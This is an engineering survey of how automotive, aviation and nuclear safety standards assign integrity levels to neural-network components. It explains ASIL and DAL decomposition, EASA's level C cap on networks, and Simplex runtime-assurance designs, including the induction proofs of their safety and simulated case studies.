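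Needless emergency braking is a separate hazard with its own safety goal, because a car behind may hit the one that stops. ISO requires engineers to decompose each requirement individually. If the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, the detectors are redundant against misses, but either one can cause a needless stop alone, so neither gets a lower level for the goal of preventing needless braking. If the car brakes only when both detectors agree, they are redundant against needless stops but not against misses. Three detectors with a two-out-of-three vote can tolerate one detector that either misses a pedestrian or reports one falsely, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes such arrangements alongside ASILs. The voter remains at the full level because it selects between channels.

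Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. Engineers can filter out some false detections with partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could reduce the error rate enough for a high ASIL, so they want ISO to require fault tolerance. They suggest running several recognisers with different models and training sets and treating disagreement as a sign of failure. This would reveal a pedestrian whom one recogniser misses, but not one whom they all miss. They also suggest letting the network choose only among actions known to be safe. That works well for the steering example, but in the pedestrian example some component still has to detect that continuing straight ahead is unsafe.

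A QM rating for the network is therefore legitimate only where safety does not depend on the network being right. A quick way to check this is to replace the network's outputs with random ones, as in step 5, which leaves the steering assistant safe but makes the driverless car unsafe.

### When the letters become arithmetic

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, every permitted split in the table adds up to the original level. ISO also lets engineers split a requirement more than once, so a D requirement can become four A(D) requirements. Two ASIL B components do not necessarily make an ASIL D system, even though their values add up to 4.

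D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, criticise this kind of "modified" ASIL algebra in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013). They found that companies apply decomposition in different ways, some inconsistent with its intent, and suggest two reasons. Carmakers have to divide a system into parts and write requirements for the suppliers of each part. Designers also build from the bottom up, trying to reach a target ASIL with components that already have one. But a component's existing rating may be for a different requirement. An ASIL B camera and an ASIL B speed sensor do not add up to an ASIL D pedestrian detector, because the speed sensor cannot detect pedestrians.

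Even the proper rules rest more on engineering judgement than on mathematics. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* criticised earlier standards for presenting this kind of credit without justification. No calculation shows that two independent ASIL B developments leave as few dangerous mistakes as one ASIL D development. The conditions for decomposition make the claim plausible, and the ratings mean very little if those conditions aren't met.

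Recent proposals for learned components do not always apply the decomposition rules strictly either. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) pairs an AI component, responsible for an ASIL D function, with a simpler monitor that engineers might verify to ASIL B and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. Under the table above, if the monitor meets B(D), the AI component must also meet B(D), but the paper assumes that this component is hard to verify and can fail silently. If the component stays at QM, the monitor and the safe-state mechanism must meet ASIL D.

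*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes redundancy and diversity instead. It cites earlier work in which a system checks at runtime whether redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, then configures suitable monitors and voters for their signals. This might let a car accept new components after it leaves the factory. For learned components, though, the check would have to show that the subsystems do not overlook the same objects, which is much harder than confirming that they run on different computers.

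### Failures without a fault

A network can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware and code work as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because its scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. The pedestrian example treated the miss as a malfunction so that the decomposition rules would apply. Strictly, an ASIL does not measure how accurate a network is when it runs as designed, and a computer built to ASIL D can correctly run a badly trained network.

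ISO 21448 covers these hazards as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or dark clothing, that expose a weakness in a function that has no fault. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Scholz and colleagues, they do this by setting acceptance criteria in place of the ASILs used in ISO 26262. A criterion can be a rate, such as the number of pedestrians missed per million kilometres. Engineers then have to quantify the benefit of redundancy, which depends on how often both channels fall short at the same moment.

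An ordinary dependent failure analysis searches for faults, so it can overlook shared weaknesses that are not faults. Fog, for example, can blind a camera and a lidar when neither is broken. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) therefore proposes several ways to extend the analysis to technological shortcomings of the kind ISO 21448 covers. The paper considers the whole chain, from cameras, radar and lidar through the perception software to the decision software, all running on high-performance chips. With such an extension, two recognisers on separate computers could pass every check for shared hardware and still fail the analysis because both struggle in the same weather or learned from the same images.

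In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its performance shortfalls. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. The guidance applies wherever engineers may place a safety requirement on the AI, whether the AI performs the function or acts as the safety mechanism, so it also covers a monitor that is itself a network.

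The specification has a clause and an annex on architectural measures but no table of ASILs for networks. ISO concluded that AI's uses vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so each project must build its own assurance argument. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), this requires developers to define enough measures, in the architecture, the development process or both, to ensure that the AI meets its safety requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors that remain. They must also argue that the combination of measures works.

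Hawkins's example is a network that recognises stop signs. The safety analysis starts with the number of signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. After accounting for the car's speed, its braking and the number of video frames in which each sign appears, the analysis requires the network to detect the sign correctly in 95% of the frames where there is a stop sign within 80 metres on the car's path. The network must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The surrounding system helps by rejecting images that are too dark or noisy, combining several frames and comparing the result with other information channels.

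A network with these requirements is not at QM in any useful sense, since the car relies on it to be right most of the time. If glare or a branch hides a sign, the network may miss it in every frame. Ten misses in a row would occur only about once in 10¹³ attempts if the network missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%. But the 95% requirement as written would allow the network to miss one sign in twenty completely, provided that it detected the others in every frame, so the developers also have to set a limit for each sign.

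Both documents are under revision. ISO marked the AI specification for revision in February 2026 and closed comments on the second working draft of a new Part 9 on 3 March 2026. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would appear in 2027 and adapt the software part of the standard to machine learning.

Until then, developers have to keep the integrity of the computer separate from the reliability of the network. Scholz and colleagues, for example, tested a network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor. The network runs on a chip suitable for ASIL D. In tests with several kinds of disturbed input, including noise and brief dropouts, more than 95% of its estimates were within the permitted error of 3°, but a constant offset in the inputs could make it less accurate. They also tried four methods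 of detecting unfamiliar inputs. None fully met its targets for offsets, scaling errors, noise, changes in load or shifts in timing, so none could have served as the ASIL D element by itself. They recommend adding system-level checks chosen for each kind of disturbance.

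## Do aviation and nuclear regulators give credit for the surrounding architecture?

Aircraft developers can also lower a part's level by adding independent parts, but not as far as carmakers can. A car's network may be rated QM if it is paired with an ASIL D limiter. In an airliner, every part whose error could contribute to a catastrophe needs at least level C. The European regulator does not yet accept a network above level C, so C is the only level possible for a network whose error could contribute to a catastrophe.

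### How aircraft developers assign levels

The method comes from ARP4754B, a guideline published in 2023 by the engineering standards body SAE International and, as ED-79B, by its European partner EUROCAE. Engineers first judge the worst effect a function's failure could have, then assign the function a level. They assign level A if the failure would be catastrophic, which usually means destroying the aircraft and killing many people. They assign B if it would be hazardous, meaning it could kill or seriously injure a few people, C if it would be major, D if it would be minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety. The function's level is called its FDAL, and each item of software or hardware that carries out the function has its own level, called an IDAL.

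Some hazards occur only if several functions or items all fail. Engineers call those functions or items a functional failure set, and if they are independent, the development assurance that the hazard requires can be divided among them. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gives the choices below, and the 2023 edition follows the same principle.

| Effect if all members fail | Level for a single member | Choices for independent members | Lowest level for the remaining members |
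|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, or two at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, or two at C | D |

Each remaining member also needs the level that its own errors would require if all the others worked. Suppose a network uses camera images to guide an aircraft to a runway, and undetected false guidance near the ground would be catastrophic. A conventional monitor compares the flight path with a radio landing signal, and a conventional autopilot makes the aircraft climb away if the two disagree. The engineers can develop the monitor and autopilot to level A and the network to level C, or all three to level B. If the network's errors would cause enough needless climbs for the engineers to classify the effect as major, the network needs level C for that reason alone.

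Level C is far more demanding than QM. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists 71 objectives for level A, 62 for C and 26 for D. At level C, developers must still trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests execute every statement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a neural network takes some part in every answer, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

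The members must also be independent in two ways. Functional independence means that they have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement can't make them all fail. Item independence means that different people build them in different ways. If two teams write separate programs from the same requirements, the programs may have lower IDALs, but the function stays at level A. If two different functions rely on the same program, that program stays at level A.

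Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) complain that aviation literature gives practitioners relatively little guidance on how the choice of architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds explanations of some areas, but only as recommendations.

### A standard practice for runtime assurance

ASTM International, another standards body, has published a design for systems whose main function developers cannot assure at all. The design, practice F3269, appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision broadened it to aircraft in general. It calls the unassured part the complex function, which can be a learned component or any other software too complicated to verify. The design surrounds this function with a monitor, a switch, an input manager that checks the data the safety functions rely on, and one or more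 backups, called recovery functions, which may also end the flight safely.

Developers must assure all four, and the sensor data they depend on, to the level the safety assessment requires, but they need not assure the complex function to that level. They must also show that the monitor acts early enough for the recovery to succeed.

The minimum assurance level in ARP4754B still applies when a developer follows F3269. An airliner developer can build the monitor, switch and recovery function to level A, but still has to agree with the regulator on a level for the network. ASTM's standards are voluntary, so developers get credit for following F3269 only where an authority accepts it as a means of compliance.

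### The European limit and its exact scope

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its position in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. At first, it will accept only applications whose "AI/ML constituents do not include IDAL A or B" items. It also says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". EASA's reasons are that operators have little experience with the guidance and that some of the hardest objectives for critical systems still lack an accepted means of compliance. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows.

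A constituent is a bounded group of one or more learned models and the data processing they need. The ban on reductions inside a constituent stops developers from getting around the cap by combining models. Suppose a function needs level B, and a developer puts two differently trained networks into one constituent and lets them vote. Under the table above, two independent members at level C could together serve a level B function. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a constituent, so both networks stay at level B, which the cap excludes.

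EASA's wording does not clearly forbid credit for a conventional backup outside the constituent. It tells developers of airborne systems to allocate levels with ARP4754B, "with adaptation", down to the constituent as a whole. In the runway example, the monitor and autopilot could carry level A and the constituent level C. The all-B choice would be ruled out, because it puts a network at level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describe the rule more broadly, as refusing any reduction justified only by the network being a subset of a larger system. EASA's sentence is narrower, but "with adaptation" leaves EASA room to apply the stricter reading. A developer who relies on the A-and-C split would be wise to get EASA's agreement before building anything.

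Elsewhere in the concept paper, EASA expects that developers of some networks will be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance (evidence that the training process has produced a sound model) or explainability. It lets them address the remaining risk through architecture, by monitoring the network's output, making the network harmless when it goes wrong and recovering through a traditional backup. Developers are more likely to need these protections as the network's role becomes more critical, and they may have to show that the protections are independent of the network. EASA lets these protections make up for gaps in the evidence about learning and explainability, but not for an incomplete safety assessment or weak information security.

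The safety assessment can take the surrounding system into account. In EASA's suggested procedure, engineers estimate the probability of each type of model failure, then analyse how conventional processing after the model changes those probabilities. If the model does badly in certain conditions, they can add architectural protection or restrict its use there. EASA also expects the system to monitor for inputs outside the conditions the network was designed for, and to keep the operation safe when they arrive. It acknowledges that such monitoring may be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images.

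EASA (2026) goes further for software tools on the ground. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The fast sorting program would meet that condition, but a network steering an aircraft usually would not.

### What the newer European proposals change

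The 2024 concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. In November 2025, it responded to the European Union's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. The draft covers more kinds of AI and more automation, including operations with no human present. EASA's summaries of NPA 2025-07 and the draft do not mention the exclusion of levels A and B, so they don't show whether EASA will keep it.

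According to mefby's personal blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would let an AI system drop one assurance level if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. The credit would be for the system's safety benefit, such as preventing accidents that crews now have, so a network with no backup might earn it. The blog also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would imitate a watchful human when no person supervises the aircraft. This would give the monitor a formal place in the rules, separate from any reduction in the network's level.

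### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA has started with individual projects. An applicant with a novel design writes to the agency, and the two sides record in an "issue paper" how the applicant will show that the design complies with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. The function is at DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who always decides.

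Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence and applies to several equipment standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, being one component of a larger piece of software did not relax the normal requirements for the network.

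The network's surroundings still mattered, but at an earlier step. Before assigning any level, engineers rated the effect of an error as small because a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Boeing's engineers similarly relied on the crew when they classed the hazard from MCAS as only major. Relying on the pilot is much safer with the cruise-level network, since the pilot has time to consider a suggested altitude and the network cannot move a control surface. But the cruise-level example provides little evidence about how the FAA would treat a network that flies the aircraft under a monitor's supervision.

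The FAA has begun to study learned components at DAL A, the highest design assurance level. It sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at General Electric companies. The paper organises its argument around the "Overarching Properties", three general claims that could replace a long list of prescribed activities: the developers understood what the system should do, the system does it, and anything else it does is harmless. It also derives requirements for containing a black-box component whose behaviour may be unpredictable. This approach can accommodate an architectural argument at DAL A, but the runway system is a worked example, not an approved product.

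### The joint standard that is still a draft

Europe and America hope to share one standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It would add steps for data, training and model verification between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee, the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change in service. Developers cannot use this issue above IDAL C. For air traffic systems on the ground, it would reach the grade that EASA's table lists beside DAL C, although EASA's 2024 limit excludes that grade.

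The committee began work in 2019. Its first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That date passed, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft in early October, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is mainly concerned with having the standard in time for its own rules, whereas the FAA objects to the emphasis on the development process. The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. For a network with a backup, these measurements are more useful than a record of careful training because they help show how often the backup will have to act.

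Level C is also about as far as conventional assurance has reached for learned systems in practice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work that made learned systems compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs, and describes standard verification as insufficient above that level. EASA's cap therefore matches the present evidence fairly well. But until the joint standard appears, each developer has to negotiate how to satisfy even level C.

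### Diversity in nuclear power stations

Nuclear regulators, by contrast, use diversity to guard against faults shared by redundant channels. A reactor protection system often has four channels so that one broken channel cannot prevent a shutdown, but a single mistake can disable all four if they run the same software. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) cites operating experience that identifies such faults as the dominant common-cause concern in digital controls, with diverse design as the established defence.

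Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1993, designers must assume that a shared software fault occurs at the same time as each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, they must provide a diverse means of performing either that function or another that gives adequate protection. The diverse means must be unlikely to suffer from the same fault. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. In 2023, the NRC began letting applicants use risk analysis to justify measures other than diversity.

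Under this policy, the main protection system must still meet the highest grade, even though the NRC also asks for the diverse means. The diverse means may have a lower grade if its quality is sufficient. In a Simplex design, by contrast, the backup has the high grade and the main controller the low one. A developer therefore cannot use the nuclear policy as a precedent for putting a network in charge of reactor protection and relying on a backup.

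A designer might try the reverse, using a network as the diverse backup to a conventional protection system. The two would be built differently, but according to Grosvenor and colleagues, the NRC's 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules on AI shows that the agency expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. They report that the assessment lists weaknesses of learned systems, including trouble with rare inputs, opaque reasoning and operating conditions that drift away from the training data. These weaknesses would matter most when the plant needed the backup, because a backup mostly acts in rare conditions.

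EASA lists a monitor with a traditional backup among the means that developers "may" use, and first asks them to decide whether they need extra protection at all. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds a system in which conventional checks can override learned models, therefore overstate at least the European position when they write that nuclear and aviation guidance "now requires this pattern".

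### Should the network's level fall?

The best reason for giving credit is that careful training of the network adds nothing to the safety claim if the conventional parts keep an aircraft safe whatever the network commands. The developer might then do more good by spending money on the monitor than on bringing the network to level C. Refusing credit can also lead to deaths if it keeps out a system that would prevent more accidents than it caused, which is the reasoning behind the reported one-level reduction in EASA's draft.

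In flight, though, conventional parts can seldom handle every command. The monitor may share a faulty sensor with the network, or the backup may need more altitude than the aircraft has left. The network's error rate then matters a great deal. Suppose catastrophes must stay below one per 10⁹ flight hours. If the network issues a dangerous command every 100 hours, the monitor and backup must miss fewer than one in 10⁷ of those commands. If it issues one every 100,000 hours, they must miss fewer than one in 10⁴, which engineers have a much better chance of demonstrating by testing.

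A floor at level C addresses this problem only indirectly, because the level describes a development process and doesn't guarantee an error rate. The FAA's demand for measured error in the finished model addresses it more directly. A sensible rule would combine the two, holding the conventional parts to the full level and requiring the network's measured error rate to be low enough for those parts to handle. The rule could then allow the network a higher error rate as the conventional parts correct more of its errors. Collision avoidance is a promising place to try this, because developers can check a network's advice against a stored table of answers.

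## How does a Simplex switch keep a system safe whatever the network outputs?

A Simplex switch accepts a network's command only if the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. Under a few assumptions, this rule provably keeps the vehicle safe even if the network's outputs are random.

### From factory upgrades to flight guidance

The Simplex design began as a way to upgrade working systems without stopping them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose line manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. Redundant computers did not solve the problem. If engineers upgrade one of three voting computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, those two outvote the third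 even when the new software has a bug.

Sha and colleagues therefore stopped comparing the computers' outputs and looked at the effect on the plant. They divided the plant's states into operational states, which the application needs; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and hazardous states, which lie in between. One computer controlled the plant while the others monitored it. If most of the monitors detected a violation of the agreed limits, another computer took control within twice the longest sampling period. Plants that could not simply shut down also had a trusted "safety unit", and new software could communicate with the rest of the system only through it.

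In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software. They could insert any bug into the application. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001, and later applied it to components that nobody could verify at all. One of Sha's examples is a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above level C but steers an autopilot certified to level A. A neural network can fill the same role, although the first Simplex systems contained none.

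### The rule and its proof

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup could take over now and keep the system admissible from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The state is admissible because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

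The recoverable states form a set R. Every state in R is admissible, and if the backup acts from a state in R, the system stays in R. R depends on the backup, so a car with weaker brakes has a smaller R.

At regular intervals, the switch computes every state that the network's command could lead to before the next check. It accepts the command only if all of these states are in R. Otherwise, the backup controls the system until the next check.

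The proof that this is safe uses induction, which extends a fact from each decision to the next:

1. The system starts in R.
2. Suppose that it is in R at some decision. If the switch accepts the network's command, the system stays in R until the next decision, because the switch has checked every state the command could lead to.
3. If the switch rejects the command, the backup acts from a state in R, so the system again stays in R.
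4. Either way, the system is in R at the next decision, where the same reasoning applies. It therefore never leaves R, and since R contains only admissible states, it never breaks a safety limit.

In this proof, the network only supplies a command, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they replace the network.

Damare, Roy and colleagues use a slightly looser rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They require the states during the interval to be safe, but only the states at its end to be recoverable. This is enough because the backup can't take over before the next decision.

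### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup brakes at 6 m/s², the switch decides every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². A car that brakes at a rate a from a speed v travels v²/2a before it stops, so from 20 m/s the backup needs 33.3 m. The switch has to act earlier than that, because the network could use the next 0.1 seconds to speed up:

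1. In 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, the car travels about 2.0 m and reaches 20.3 m/s.
2. From 20.3 m/s, the backup needs 20.3²/12, or about 34.3 m, to stop.
3. The backup must therefore take over if the obstacle is nearer than about 36.4 m.

If the switch accepted full acceleration at 36.0 m, the car would have about 0.4 m less than it needs to stop by the next decision. Even with perfect braking from then on, it would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s. If the backup takes over at 36.4 m instead, the car stops with about 3 m to spare.

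The threshold of 36.4 m is safe for any command the network can output, but it is stricter than necessary for most of them. If the command is only to hold speed, the switch could safely accept it down to about 35.3 m. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to check whether a command is safe. Engineers can shrink R by the most that any command could change the state in one interval, which gives the fixed threshold. If the system's behaviour is fully predictable, the switch can instead simulate the actual command for one interval. If it isn't, the switch can compute all the states that might follow.

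The example also shows the risk of checking only the present state, as Nesti and colleagues did with their pendulum. If the switch waited until 33.3 m, the car could accelerate past the last recoverable point between two decisions. A present-state check is sound only if engineers first shrink the region, as the 36.4 m threshold does.

A more capable backup lets the network stay in control in more situations. If the backup braked at only 3 m/s² because passengers would not tolerate harder braking, it would have to take over at about 70.7 m. If the backup can only brake, states where only swerving would avoid a collision also count as unrecoverable.

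### What the proof assumes

Each step of the induction depends on something that engineers have to establish separately.

| Assumption | Where the proof needs it | What it means for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | The first decision | The obstacle is at least 33.3 m away when the network takes control at 20 m/s |
| Correct model of the system | Predicting the effects of the network's command and of the backup | The brakes achieve 6 m/s², the network cannot exceed 3 m/s², and the obstacle does not move |
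| True estimate of the state | Deciding whether a state is in R | The measured speed and distance are right, or the switch allows for their largest errors |
| Verified backup | Staying in R after a rejected command | The backup applies full braking from every state in R |
| Timely switch | Both cases, which last only one interval | The backup's braking begins by the next decision |

The network must also be unable to corrupt the switch or the backup, which is why it is isolated from them. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the car that switches at 36.4 m hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

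### Finding the recoverable states

For a car driving straight at a wall, a formula from school physics gives the exact boundary of R. Few real systems have such a formula, so engineers usually have to use a smaller set that they can prove recoverable. The backup will then take over needlessly in every recoverable state outside that set.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns each state a number which never rises while the backup is in control. If a state's number is below some level, it stays below that level. Engineers then look for a level at which all the states are admissible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring with a damper, whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. The controlled weight accelerates at −x − v, and the Lyapunov function is

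V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

The rate of change of V is −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive, so V cannot rise. The states with V below 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square. Once the weight is inside the ellipse, it can't leave. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, and some states outside the ellipse are recoverable too.

For linear systems, a computer can find the function V and the backup together. It searches for a matrix that defines the ellipse, requiring that V decrease while the backup is in control and that the ellipse stay within the limits. Engineers can write both kinds of condition as linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation programs solve efficiently. The early Simplex designs used this method. According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, no equally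 direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which has kept the traditional design from wider use.

Offline reachability can handle nonlinear systems by calculating in advance which states lead to which others. One version divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the backup can't avoid them. The switch then only has to look up the current state. The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by position and speed needs 10,000 points, but an aircraft described by 16 variables needs 10³².

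Real-time reachability avoids the grid by examining only the states near the vehicle while it is moving. The switch predicts where the command leads, simulates the backup from there, and accepts the command if the backup safely reaches a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can prove a smaller set safe in advance if the switch runs a longer simulation, but a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

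A barrier function measures the safety margin the backup has left. It is negative in every unsafe state, and it never falls from positive to negative while the backup is in control. For the car, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance works as a barrier function. It equals about 2.7 m when the car is 36.0 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, and it stays constant under full braking.

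Damare and colleagues turned barrier functions into a switching rule that takes little computation. The switch estimates the function's value at the next decision from its present value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest error the estimate could have. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if any variable could cross its limit before the next decision. One of their methods trains a neural network to propose the barrier function, then checks it with an optimisation program, which rejects a wrong proposal before anyone relies on it.

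Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a group of local power sources and consumers that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar unit's inverter, with a conventional voltage controller as the backup. The backup took over in time even when the network received inputs designed to provoke a dangerous command.

Barrier functions also let a filter correct the network's command instead of replacing it, by choosing the closest safe command. At 36.0 m, the filter could cut the car's acceleration from 3 m/s² to just under 2 and still leave enough room for the backup to stop the car. The next decision would then require full braking, however, so practical filters also limit how quickly the remaining room may shrink. Filtering this way gives a smoother ride than sudden switching but takes more computation.

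### Neural Simplex and handing control back

In the original design, a controller that produced an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person turned it on again. That is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade but wasteful for a network that makes one bad decision in an hour. But if the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, wearing out actuators and jolting passengers.

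Phan and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for taking it away. In one version, the switch simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if none of its commands would trigger the backup again. In another, the system must first be some distance inside the recoverable region. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, their simulated rover needed at least 0.41 m of clear space to be recoverable, but the network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

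They also retrained the network while the backup was in control. The network kept outputting commands, but the actuators never received them. A simulation calculated what each command would have done, and the training program penalised those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. Because the switch checks the retrained network's commands as before, a bad update can reduce performance but not safety.

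The rover had to reach a target through a field of 12 obstacles. Out of 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which supplied about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the old and new networks without a backup from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
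| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of the original training, probably because they concentrated on situations in which the network had gone wrong. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results provide little evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar terrain. Eight failures remained, so the network still needed the switch.

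In a second simulation, a network controlled an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only turn the pump off, since insulin can't be removed from the body once delivered. The switch therefore had to predict whether the insulin already delivered would push blood glucose too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the next 9,600.

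A network that learns only from corrected commands can come to depend on the safety switch, because it gets no information about which of its own commands were dangerous. In one experiment with an inverted pendulum, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network only on the replacement. After training, the network output unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. When the program kept the unrecoverable command as a penalised example, the network output none.

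### Black-Box Simplex and the stored plan

Verifying a backup for every state in which it might take over can be as hard as verifying the main controller. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this with a switch that always keeps a safe course it has already checked, so it never relies on the backup to find one later.

At each decision, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command.
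2. The backup proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends in a way that stays safe indefinitely. For the car, this might be to continue for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a halt.
3. The switch simulates the plan from start to finish. If disturbances or measurement errors matter, it computes all the states that could result.
4. If the whole plan is safe, the switch stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command, which is the network's.
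5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the switch carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The proof is again by induction. The system begins with a safe plan, and the switch replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. When a plan reaches its last command, the system repeats that command for as long as necessary. The system stays safe even if the backup is wrong, slow or itself a neural network. Safety still depends as much as before on the model, the state estimate and the checking program being correct.

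Under a second theorem, which concerns performance, the network's command always reaches the actuators if the network proposes only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe plan. A poor backup therefore makes the system more cautious than necessary, but not less safe.

In one simulation, Mehmood and colleagues placed 12 robots around a circle and sent each to the opposite side. Both controllers solved optimisation problems that are not guaranteed to have a solution, and the switch rejected their plans ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7. With seven robots and uncertain measurements or movements, the safety calculation took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop.

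The harder test used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of small neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had worked mainly with pairs of aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues extended it to groups without verifying the result. They compared the networks acting alone with the same networks combined with the switch, which required a separation of 1,500 feet.

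| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made every aircraft take a long detour, whereas the switch allowed nearly straight paths. With 15, the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

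The largest test could use a margin of half a foot because the simulation was exactly predictable. In real flight, the switch would have to allow for wind and position errors, so it would reject more plans. The theorem also treats all 15 aircraft as one system, so every aircraft must follow the shared plan.

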